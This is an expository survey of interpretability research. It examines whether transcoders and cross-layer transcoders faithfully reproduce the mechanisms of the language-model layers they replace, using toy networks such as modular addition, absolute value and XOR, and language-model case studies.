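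One remedy is to train on several arrangements at once. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied how training a language model to reason at length had changed its MLPs. They kept the MLPs from before this training and added a small transcoder beside each one to supply the change. Their loss includes the KL divergence and the squared error at each layer, plus a "bridging" term with two parts:

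- Run the replacement up to some layer, pass its activation to the real reasoning model for the remaining layers, and compare the predictions with the real model's.
- Start with the real model and switch to the replacement partway, then make the same comparison.

If the replacement encoded information in a way that only its own later layers could decode, the original model's layers would decode it incorrectly, and the first part would penalise this. Unlike squared error, the bridging term does not penalise differences that have no effect on the predictions. It would add nothing for a single end-to-end SAE, because all the later layers already belong to the original model.

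In a 28-layer model, the most accurate version had about 10 active features per layer for each token and disagreed with the real model's top token 9.2% of the time. With the old MLPs and no transcoders, the figure was 28.5%. Hu and colleagues then used the transcoders in only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer. The predictions were always closer to the real model's than with transcoders in every layer, and they got steadily closer as fewer layers used transcoders. Hu and colleagues conclude that each transcoder approximates its own layer and doesn't rely on later ones to repair its errors. The tests on the first and last few layers support this only weakly, because they repeat arrangements used in training for the bridging term. The single-layer test is better evidence, since most of its arrangements were new.

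### Two networks that add in different ways

An SAE leaves the rest of the model unchanged, which limits how far the computation can depart from the original, but two separately trained networks can differ throughout. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around to 0 at 59. They examined two networks that gave the right answer every time. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other had constant attention, which didn't depend on the numbers being added.

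Both networks place the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock with 0 at 0 degrees, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The ordinary transformer appeared to add the angles. For 10 + 3, the total is 390 degrees, the same position as 30, so the answer is 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. The algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible.

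The network with constant attention used the "pizza" algorithm. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which for 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 7 and 6, which also add up to 1, the midpoint is at 195 degrees and close to the edge. The midpoint of every pair with this sum lies on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, which it can do with absolute values and no multiplication.

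The pizza algorithm fails for numbers opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, while the clock network got every answer right.

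To tell the algorithms apart, the researchers nudged the vectors for the two input numbers and measured how the logits responded. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so a nudge to either should have the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of nudging one vector depends on the other vector. The average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the ordinary transformer.

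The logits also differed. On a single circle, the pizza algorithm gives the right answer a score of 0.97 for the inputs 7 and 6 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, while the clock algorithm gives 1 for both. So the two networks gave the same answers but scored them differently. Accuracy couldn't distinguish them, but their full output probabilities might have. This weakens the case as a warning about KL divergence, which compares those probabilities.

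Whether the algorithms are different depends partly on how much detail counts. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons in these networks narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and together the groups leave only one. By this standard, insertion sort and selection sort are also one algorithm, since both build up a sorted list one number at a time. A researcher who wants to know which pairs of numbers are hard for a network would still need the more detailed description.

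Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), arguing that the clock algorithm doesn't arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons in hundreds of trained networks, and in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both designs, each group of related neurons arranged the pairs of numbers in a disc, as adding two points on a circle would. The clock algorithm should have produced a circle by this stage.

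This is strong evidence against the original account of the clock network, but it doesn't show that the two networks compute in the same way. Zhong and colleagues' nudging test still distinguishes them. Both findings can be true because the discs describe activations for the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, while the nudges test how a network responds to vectors that don't represent any number.

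## Does matching every layer force the same computation?

Zhong and colleagues compared finished networks, which were free to differ at every stage. Transcoders have much less freedom, because researchers usually train each one to reproduce the output of a single MLP. Olah gives this as a reason why a replacement's mechanism can differ from the original's only to a limited extent. Each transcoder must turn a layer's true input into its true output in one step, with one simple nonlinearity, so the replacement can't compute differently across many layers and still produce the right output.

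For example, insertion sort and selection sort finish with the same list, but their lists differ after one step. Olah thinks that two sorting programs forced to have the same memory after every step would probably be the same program.

This is a good argument. If transcoders match the model at every layer, the replacement can't postpone a calculation from layer 5 to layer 9, and it must contain any intermediate result that the model passes from one layer to the next. This constraint is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to later layers. But the argument is weaker when the steps being matched are larger, and a whole MLP is a large step. It also assumes that the match is exact and holds for every input, while researchers measure an approximate match on a sample of text.

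### What can differ within a step

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes two programs that have the same memory after every step but do very different amounts of work. Both use a tree of 63 yes-or-no facts to choose one of 64 answers. The first follows a single path down the tree, checking six facts, each chosen based on the results so far, and then looks up the answer. The second checks all 63 facts every time. Each program does all this in one step, so comparing the memory before and after that step can't distinguish them.

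Blass and colleagues count them as the same algorithm. They argue that anyone who cares about the lookups should describe the programs in finer steps, with each lookup recorded in memory. In *Exact Exploration* (2009), they define a stricter equivalence, which also requires two programs to examine the same parts of memory within each step. One of their examples is a program that removes duplicate files. A sensible version compares the sizes of two files first and reads the contents only if the sizes are equal. A wasteful version always compares both sizes and contents. The two versions delete the same files, but the wasteful one reads huge files even when their sizes already show that they differ.

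For transcoders, one step is one MLP. A transcoder's features are meant to describe the MLP's internal computation, that is, which patterns it detects and what it adds to the residual stream for each. Matching the MLP's output doesn't directly test that description. A finer comparison would require looking at the neurons.

### Matching on a sample and matching everywhere

Reconstruction error on a sample of text shows only how well the transcoder does on that sample. Ladner and Althoff tried to cover the inputs between the sampled ones. For each GPT-2 layer, they took the activations produced by a sentence and by versions of it with synonyms, and enclosed them in a continuous region. They then looked for the largest error that an SAE or a transcoder makes anywhere in that region. They couldn't compute this exactly, so they used a search for inputs with high error to get a lower bound and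 a formal verifier to get an upper bound.

Ladner and Althoff report a substantial gap between GPT-2 and its approximations at every layer. The gap was generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs. The upper and lower bounds on the gap both rose in later layers, so the increase isn't only due to an overly cautious verifier. The test is strict because the region it covers can include activations that no sentence produces. Training with the verifier in the loop cut the upper bound by about 90% for an SAE at layer 6, so at least some of the gap is avoidable.

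In one simple kind of network, a replacement layer with no error on any possible input would usually have the same units as the original. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) studies networks with one layer of ReLU units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns it if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The paper proves that for a dense set of weights, meaning that every network of this kind is arbitrarily close to one in the set, only trivial changes preserve the function. These are reordering the units, and multiplying a unit's input weights by a positive number while dividing its output weight by the same number.

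The exceptions come from the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. These two networks, from Ramakrishnan's paper, give the same output for every pair of inputs:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

g = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

For the inputs 3 and 0, only the first unit of f is active. It contributes 1, and the output is −5. In g, the first unit is inactive and the other two contribute 4 and 1, but the output is also −5. The two networks produce the same output with opposite sets of units active.

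The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes an earlier proof that such alternatives can arise only if two units switch on at the same boundary. But the three units of f all have different boundaries, so alternatives can also arise without a shared boundary. These exceptions are still rare because the weights have to satisfy an exact equation. In f, the input weights of the three units add up to zero.

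Transcoders have more freedom than the theorem allows. They usually have many more units than the MLP they imitate, and some have extra parts. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) proposes skip transcoders, which add a linear path from the input to the output. If a model computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a skip transcoder could compute it as 2·ReLU(x) − x. For x = −3, the model's second unit is active, while the skip transcoder has no active unit and gets the answer from the linear path alone. The two formulas agree for every x, so comparing inputs and outputs could not distinguish them. The skip version also has fewer active units, so a sparsity penalty would favour it.

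### Imitating a real MLP

Uniqueness also depends on an exact match, and a close match leaves much more room for the neurons to differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained networks to imitate one MLP in Gemma 3 4B. The networks had the same design as the MLP, and the largest had the same number of neurons, 10,240, so it could in principle have become an exact copy. Its FVU was 0.023, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7, and 52.2% had one with at least 0.9.

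A network with 1,280 neurons still explained about 85% of the variance. It had enough neurons to copy an eighth of the original ones, but it had counterparts for only 0.9% of them, or about 90. A wider network also had no counterpart for an original neuron that fires on the opening parenthesis of an aside. Its output still moved in roughly the right direction at these tokens, mainly through neurons for em dashes, for commas and line breaks, and for digits. It had a neuron for the parentheses before citations, but that neuron pushed the output opposite to the original neuron's direction.

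In some released transcoders, much of the activity comes from features that match single neurons in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both its encoder and its decoder closely match those of one neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, 5.9% of the features in one transcoder were neuron features, but they accounted for 57.9% of all feature activity. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. This supports Olah's argument that matching a model layer by layer limits how far the mechanism can differ from the original. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, however, neuron features accounted for almost none of the activity.

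The other features are harder to interpret. Some may combine several neurons that work together, and others may be artefacts of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders, each with a million features, from different random starts. Only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. Nobody knows Gemma's correct features, so these comparisons can't show that any particular feature is wrong. Olah used a model simple enough to write down to show that.

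### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah's model has a single layer and computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two ReLU units per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most of the numbers in a typical input are zero, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. Olah trained transcoders to imitate the model, with a penalty on active features. On ordinary data, the transcoders learned almost exactly these units.

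Olah then changed the training data but not the model. One particular input,

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …)

now made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder learned an additional feature that detects p and outputs p. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The model has no such unit, and handles p in the same way as any other input, one number at a time.

A datapoint feature of this kind could be

d = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

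which adds d to each of the first three outputs. For p, the sum is 3, so d is 1 and the output is exactly right. If the first number drops to 0.9, the model returns (0.9, 1, 1). But d also drops to 0.9, so the datapoint feature alone returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A change in the first input has altered the second and third outputs, which never happens in the model.

The datapoint feature rarely causes such errors on ordinary data, because it activates only when all three numbers are positive and add up to more than 2. If each number is nonzero a tenth of the time, that happens about once in 48,000 ordinary inputs. Nearly all its activity comes from p itself, where it causes no error. If the test data contain the same repeats of p, the reconstruction will look perfect on p even though the transcoder handles it by the wrong mechanism.

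### Why the penalty favours memorising

The model's own units would also reproduce p exactly, so adding a datapoint feature doesn't make the transcoder more accurate. It makes the transcoder sparser, because p then needs only one active feature instead of three. To penalize active features, Olah applied tanh to the strength of each one and added up the results. Tanh rises quickly from zero and levels off at 1, so the total is close to the number of active features, about 3 for the ordinary solution and 1 for the datapoint feature. A standard penalty on total strength gave messier results, with duplicate features.

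The saving is real only if the three ordinary features stay silent on p. If they were active as well, the transcoder would have four active features and would output (2, 2, 2). Olah found that these features had rotated so that they no longer responded to p. For the first feature, the smallest rotation that achieves this without a threshold replaces ReLU(x₁) with

ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2)

which is zero for p. The direction has turned by about 35 degrees. The table shows what happens if the other two features rotate in the same way and the features for negative numbers stay as they were. These weights are an illustration, not the ones Olah's transcoder learned.

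| First three inputs | Model's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 |
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 0, −0.8, 0 | 0, 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 |

The rotated features remove half of the datapoint feature's error in the second row but add new errors in the last two. A trained transcoder can reduce these new errors, for example by rotating the features less and adding a threshold, but memorising p still causes some error on other inputs.

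This trade-off explains why a datapoint feature needs both repetition and a sparsity penalty. If p is a fraction r of the training data and the penalty has weight λ, the average saving per input is about

2 · λ · r

because each appearance of p needs two fewer active features. The saving has to outweigh the errors on other inputs, which don't depend much on λ or r as long as p is a small part of the data. Without the penalty there is nothing to save, and without repetition the saving almost never occurs. Olah varied both and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. At 5% repetition, memorising was only marginally worthwhile.

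To detect datapoint features in these experiments, Olah compared how much a feature explains of p as a whole with how much it explains of any one number in p. By this measure, the feature d scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and an ordinary feature scores zero. Olah calls the measure crude. It also wouldn't work on a language model, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

The experiment shows that a transcoder can imitate a layer closely and still use a mechanism that the layer lacks, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all its claims. Olah also eliminated the problem, at least in this example, by penalising differences between the two networks' Jacobians.

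### Wrong or just untidy?

Olah distinguishes a lack of faithfulness from a lack of simplicity. A transcoder is unfaithful if it describes a mechanism that the model doesn't use. It lacks simplicity if it describes the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, for instance by using many separate features to approximate a single feature that varies smoothly. Olah thinks unfaithfulness is more serious, because a researcher can still learn true things from a complicated description, even if it takes longer to understand.

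In the absolute-value model, a transcoder that split ReLU(x₁) into two identical features of half the strength would only be untidy. The datapoint feature is unfaithful because it misrepresents why the model outputs p. The skip transcoder's formula, 2·ReLU(x) − x, is harder to classify. It always predicts the right output, so it correctly describes what the layer computes, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which units compute it. Olah accepts that faithfulness is probably a matter of degree, and that many complaints about transcoders involve both untidiness and unfaithfulness.

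A datapoint feature isn't always a mistake either, since language models very likely do memorise some of their training data. The term comes from *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, in which Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) found such features in the models themselves. They trained small networks to compress 10,000 sparse features into a two-dimensional layer. With little data, the networks gave each training example its own direction, but with plenty of data they represented five of the features and largely ignored the rest. In a follow-up published with the paper, Adam Jermyn used 30,000 examples and repeated one of them five times. The network gave the repeated example its own direction alongside four general features, apparently in place of the fifth.

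So if a transcoder has a feature for a famous quotation, the model may have one too. The risk is greater when the transcoder's training encourages memorisation in a way the model's training didn't. One possible source is the sparsity penalty, which language models normally train without. Another is the training text, since researchers may train the transcoder on text in which different passages repeat.

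### Repetition in real text

Real training data contain repeats. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* noted in 2022 that language models see some sentences, paragraphs and whole documents more than once, because deduplication is imperfect or because developers repeat high-quality text on purpose. But no passage comes close to 5% of a normal dataset. The vector that enters the MLP also has to repeat, and it changes with the preceding text, so a common phrase produces many similar vectors rather than one identical vector.

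The closest equivalent to p is probably the marker that many models place at the start of every text. Nothing comes before it, so its activation is the same every time. In texts of 128 tokens, it would make up 0.8% of the training vectors unless the researchers left it out, as many do. Padding is similar, and most of the positions used to train the transcoders in *DifFRACT* were padding. But a special feature for the opening marker could well be faithful, since language models often treat the first token very differently from the others.

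Real transcoders could also memorise datapoints that are repeated much less often than in Olah's toy model. There, p needs only three features. If an input needed 50, as is typical for a real transcoder, a datapoint feature would save 49 of them, and each ordinary feature would have to rotate by only about 8 degrees to stay inactive on that input. Memorising would then save more features and probably do less damage to other inputs. But the vectors for a real phrase vary, and a feature that has to activate on all of them would be more likely to respond to other text as well.

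The best evidence from language models concerns bigrams, pairs of words that often occur together, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 that each appeared at least three times per million tokens. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, they looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best identified each bigram, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. This text contained the bigram in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in none for neurons.

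This resembles Olah's result, in that the transcoder has a dedicated feature for a frequent input and the model has no single unit for it. But the model could still represent bigrams with groups of neurons. A simple classifier that read eight neurons could distinguish a bigram from cases where only one of its words appeared, with nearly perfect accuracy. The transcoder's feature is a fair summary of those neurons if the model combines them as the classifier does, but otherwise it describes a step that isn't part of the model's computation.

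Some of the difference comes from how researchers train the transcoder. For Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder had a dedicated feature for 21.7% of the bigrams and a plain TopK transcoder for only 2.6%, although both identified bigrams about equally well. Both imitate the same model, so at least one figure is a poor guide to how many bigram detectors Qwen has. In some models, however, single neurons can specialise in bigrams. Gemma 4 26B-A4B sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, and by the same check, neurons in those sub-networks were dedicated to 20.1% of the bigrams. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the original models represent the bigram features that transcoders find.

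## What happens when a replacement can skip layers?

Olah argues that matching every layer limits how far a replacement's mechanism can drift. This assumes that each transcoder supplies the output of only one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs, so a feature in layer 1 can supply part of what the model computes in layer 9. This makes graphs of the model's computation shorter and easier to read, but it also lets a replacement match every layer's output while leaving out intermediate steps that the model takes.

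### One feature for several layers

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the MLP in layer 6 receives nearly everything that the MLP in layer 5 received. The two can work almost in parallel, each computing part of the same feature from the same information. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Per-layer transcoders would need one feature in each layer to describe this shared computation.

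Features can also stay in the residual stream long after a layer produces them. In a hypothetical example from the same note, a model combines features 1 and 2 to form feature 3, and all three persist. Training a separate SAE at every layer would produce 13 features, and most of the arrows between them would only show a feature causing itself one layer later. An ideal dictionary shared between layers would have three features and a simple graph. According to the note, though, the resulting causal description probably differs from the model's own.

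A CLT gives each feature one encoder and several decoders. Its prediction for the MLP output at layer 3 is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃·z₁ + D₂₃·z₂ + D₃₃·z₃

where z₁ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the directions that those features write to layer 3. A model with 26 layers needs 351 such decoder matrices, compared with 26 for per-layer transcoders. CLTs are therefore expensive, though less so than they were. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained one for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs.

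The main benefit is shorter paths from input to output. Ameisen and colleagues report an average length of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. They also report replacement scores of 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. This score is the share of the influence on the output that a graph traces back to the input tokens rather than to reconstruction errors. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, five organisations replicated the method and also found that CLTs generally scored higher, even with the same number of parameters.

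A CLT can raise its replacement score by shortening paths, whether or not the model's own computation is that short. Suppose a fifth of the input to every node in a graph comes from errors. A path with two such steps then traces 64% of its influence back to the tokens, and a path with four steps only 41%. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, the graph accounted for almost the same share of important nodes' input with both methods (0.80 and 0.78), which suggests that much of the CLT's advantage in replacement score came from taking fewer steps.

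Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the CLT may have shortened a path too much. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT merged them into features at layer 1, as intended. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through later layers. None of this interaction appears in the CLT's graph. If the model does this, they write, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

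### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, propose a way to tell when one CLT feature can fairly represent several layers. It can if the layers all add to the same feature. If an earlier layer instead produces an intermediate result that a later layer turns into something else, the model has taken two steps and the graph should show both. One sign of two steps is that the intermediate result lies in a different direction from the final one. The decisive test is to block the intermediate result on its way from one layer to the next, which should break a two-step computation but do little harm if the layers were only repeating each other.

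To have a case where the answer was certain, they set the weights of a small network by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 1 has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

All nine values have their own place in the residual stream.

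When a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, both pairs differ, so the answer should be true. In layer 0, e and h are 1 while f and g are 0. Layer 1 then computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means true. If d changes to −1, h drops to 0, and layer 1 returns 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly without activating any features in layer 1. It used only eight features, all in layer 0, which together formed a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and supplied the intermediate results and the final answer directly. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and set its intermediate results to zero.

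A simplified version of a feature for a true case, with weights chosen here for illustration, would be

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

The lookup feature equals 1 for the input above and 0 for the other 15. Its layer 0 decoder adds 1 to e and h, and its layer 1 decoder adds 1 to i. The output of both layers is right, but the answer comes directly from the four inputs, whereas the model computes it from e and h. If a researcher erased e between the two layers, the model's answer would change from 1 to 0. The lookup feature would still add 1 to i, because its value was computed from the four inputs before e was erased.

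The per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the two steps. The layer 1 transcoder had nonzero encoder weights only for e, f, g and h, and it was active only when the answer was true, just like the model's neuron. Its training didn't strictly require this. It could also have learned a lookup table, because the values of a, b, c and d are still in the residual stream at layer 1, but it couldn't leave the computation to layer 0.

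The CLT matches the model's residual stream after both layers but computes the answer differently. Olah's comparison with sorting programs fails here because a CLT can store a result outside the residual stream. Its feature strengths, fixed at layer 0, are still available when it produces layer 1's output, and nothing in the residual stream shows that the answer has already been computed.

Lange and colleagues argue that a lookup table does harm even if it is right for every possible input, because people use a CLT to learn how the model reached its answer, and here the CLT's account is wrong. Researchers who care about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs would want more evidence.

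### Why extra decoders are cheap

Lange and colleagues argue that the usual training loss encourages this kind of shortcut. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty for one feature at one token is

λ · tanh(c · ‖D‖ · z)

where z is the feature's strength, c a constant, and D all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the length of D is √N. If N separate features each write to one layer, their lengths add up to N. For nine layers, that is 3 for the shared feature and 9 for the separate ones.

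A CLT already needs some active features in layer 0 to reconstruct that layer's output. Giving those features more decoders incurs a much smaller sparsity penalty than activating new features in later layers. A TopK CLT doesn't have this penalty, so the extra decoders aren't penalized at all.

This discount makes sense when the nine layers really share one feature, since the design is meant to encourage the CLT to represent that feature once. But the loss rewards low error and few active features, and a shortcut can also achieve both, so a low loss doesn't show which case applies.

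Because the tanh never exceeds 1, the discount can be much larger than √N. The table gives the penalty, in units of λ, for writing equally to nine layers. "Size" is the value inside the tanh for one layer alone. The last column uses the sum of the nine decoder vectors' lengths instead of the length of the joined vector, a fix that Lange and colleagues propose.

| Size per layer | Nine separate features | One feature, joined decoders | One feature, summed lengths |
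|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 6.85 | 0.995 | 1.00 |

A weak feature incurs about a third of the penalty that nine separate features would, as expected from the √N argument, while a strong one incurs about a seventh.

The toy network illustrates this incentive poorly. On a true input, the shortcut gives the CLT one active feature where the model has three active neurons (two in layer 0 and one in layer 1). But on the other 12 inputs, the CLT has two or three active features and the model has at most one active neuron. Averaged over all 16 inputs, the CLT has about 2 active features and the model has 1.25 active neurons. A CLT that copied the model's neurons, with a constant offset for each output, would have been sparser than the trained one. The experiment shows that a CLT can learn the shortcut, but a preference for fewer active features can't be the whole reason this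 one did.

Lange and colleagues themselves raise another objection, which is that a network with 16 possible inputs is unusually easy to replace with a lookup table. Shallow networks can approximate deep ones, but they often need many more units. If the toy network had to check that the two inputs differed in each of ten pairs, the two-step method would need 21 neurons, while a lookup table of the same kind would need 1,024 features, one for each true case. No CLT has enough features to use a lookup table for everything a language model computes.

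A replacement that can skip layers could act as a lookup table for the most common cases. The loss penalises features only when they are active, so a large table adds no more to the penalty than a small one as long as few entries apply at a time. The dictionary's size limits the number of entries, and training should use the available features where they reduce the penalty most. As with Olah's repeated datapoint, the best candidates would be inputs that occur often and would otherwise need many active features, such as a well-known passage of text.

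### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs. If CLTs shift computation into earlier layers, their early layers should have more active features than their later ones. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, summing the losses across layers, so that both methods could distribute active features unevenly.

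In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had a similar number in every layer. The joint training makes this a fair comparison, and the difference rules out the explanation that GPT-2's early activations simply need more features.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can have the most active features in its early layers without having skipped any steps. If a feature appears in layer 0 and persists through ten more layers, per-layer transcoders may represent it in every layer, while a perfectly faithful CLT would represent it once, in layer 0. The early layers of that CLT would therefore have the most active features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that really persists can look the same as a shortcut past the layers in between.

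Not every CLT has this pattern, either. In the joint report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, one team found that the number of active features generally increased with depth, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. That team used TopK designs, which don't penalise extra decoders, so the incentive to use early features should have been at least as strong. In other CLTs, an uneven distribution could come partly from initialisation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released CLTs for two small Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. They initialised their multi-layer dictionaries by taking features from single-layer ones, starting with the earliest layer and leaving out later features that resembled those already chosen.

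The other sign is in the graphs, where Lange and colleagues traced the most likely next token in Gemma 2 2B back through a published CLT and through published per-layer transcoders. They report using 60 prompts, split equally between memorised passages, purpose-written prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet, though the results caption gives 45. For each layer, they added up the positive contributions from all features up to that layer and divided by the total. With per-layer transcoders, this share rose roughly in a straight line, so all layers contributed about equally. With the CLT, nearly all of the contributions came from layers 0 and 1.

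This difference is striking, but part of it may arise because the calculation assigns each feature to the layer where it reads, even if it mostly writes to later ones. In open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features unlike any single neuron generally have over 80% of their decoder's length in later layers. The two sets of transcoders also came from different research groups, so they may differ in other ways. Even so, a researcher can learn very little about the other 24 layers of a 26-layer model from a graph in which almost everything comes from the first two.

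### Two accounts of the MIT License

The MIT License, a standard text included with a lot of software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost complete confidence. Lange and colleagues asked whether this prediction comes only from memorization or also from general knowledge of English. The two kinds of transcoder led to opposite conclusions.

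In the per-layer graph, two groups of features in late layers combine to produce "sell". One group promotes any form of the word, including "sold", "selling" and "sale". It receives input from features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences. It also receives some input directly from words in the licence, which may reflect memorisation. The other group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". On this account, the model applies its usual grammar to the licence, and memorisation adds a correction.

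The CLT's graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell", and another that is active at every comma in this particular list. But these connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active almost all the time. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in this graph to the group for present-tense verbs. If this graph is right, the model recognises the passage and looks up the next word.

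They then tested whether the verb features were specific to the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the other prompts. When they pushed the model's activations against these features with a strength of −0.7, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on a licence they had invented also changed the form of the predicted verbs, to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

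The intervention changed Gemma's own predictions, which is good evidence that the directions matter to the model. If the features were active only on the MIT License, a CLT could reasonably have absorbed them into a single feature for that text. But they are also active on other lists, so a complete account of the model should include them somewhere.

It is less certain whether the model relies on them for the licence. Pushing against a direction that favours "sell" over "selling" could change the prediction even if the model had retrieved "sell" from memory by some other route. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right, and that the per-layer transcoders might have added a step that doesn't exist. Blocking the verb information between the layers that produce it and the layers that use it would settle the question. This test worked in the toy network, but it is much harder in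 a language model because the intermediate results don't have their own dimensions.

This CLT may also have missed the feature by chance, since any dictionary of limited size will miss some. Lange and colleagues think that the sparsity penalty makes such gaps systematic. They say they became interested in the problem when findings that looked robust with per-layer transcoders often failed to reappear with CLTs. But they present only this one case in detail, which isn't enough to tell a systematic bias from a chance omission.

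The same uncertainty affects research on arithmetic. The joint report cites other researchers' evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but graphs made with transcoders show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. The report attributes this to training that preserves information but not its geometry, so a lookup table in a graph may come from the transcoder even when it skips no layers.

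### Changes to CLT training

Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, one for each layer, instead of concatenating the vectors and taking the length of the result. A feature that writes to N layers would then be penalized about as much as N separate features. They hadn't trained a CLT this way when they proposed it.

Hansen, who trained CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, had tried something similar and reported little difference in how active features were spread across the layers. The change also made decoder lengths vary more, so the constant inside the tanh was harder to choose. Hansen suggests that a separate penalty on decoder length might help.

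The tanh may explain why the change had so little effect. In the table, summing the lengths raises a weak feature's penalty from 0.29 to 0.72, close to the 0.90 for nine separate features. It raises a strong feature's penalty only from 0.995 to 1.00, compared with 6.85 for nine separate features. Summing could remove the discount fully only if the penalty didn't level off, or if each layer had its own tanh. Hansen's result doesn't rule out that the change makes CLTs more faithful, because it comes from a few informal experiments and the spread of active features is only an indirect sign of skipping.

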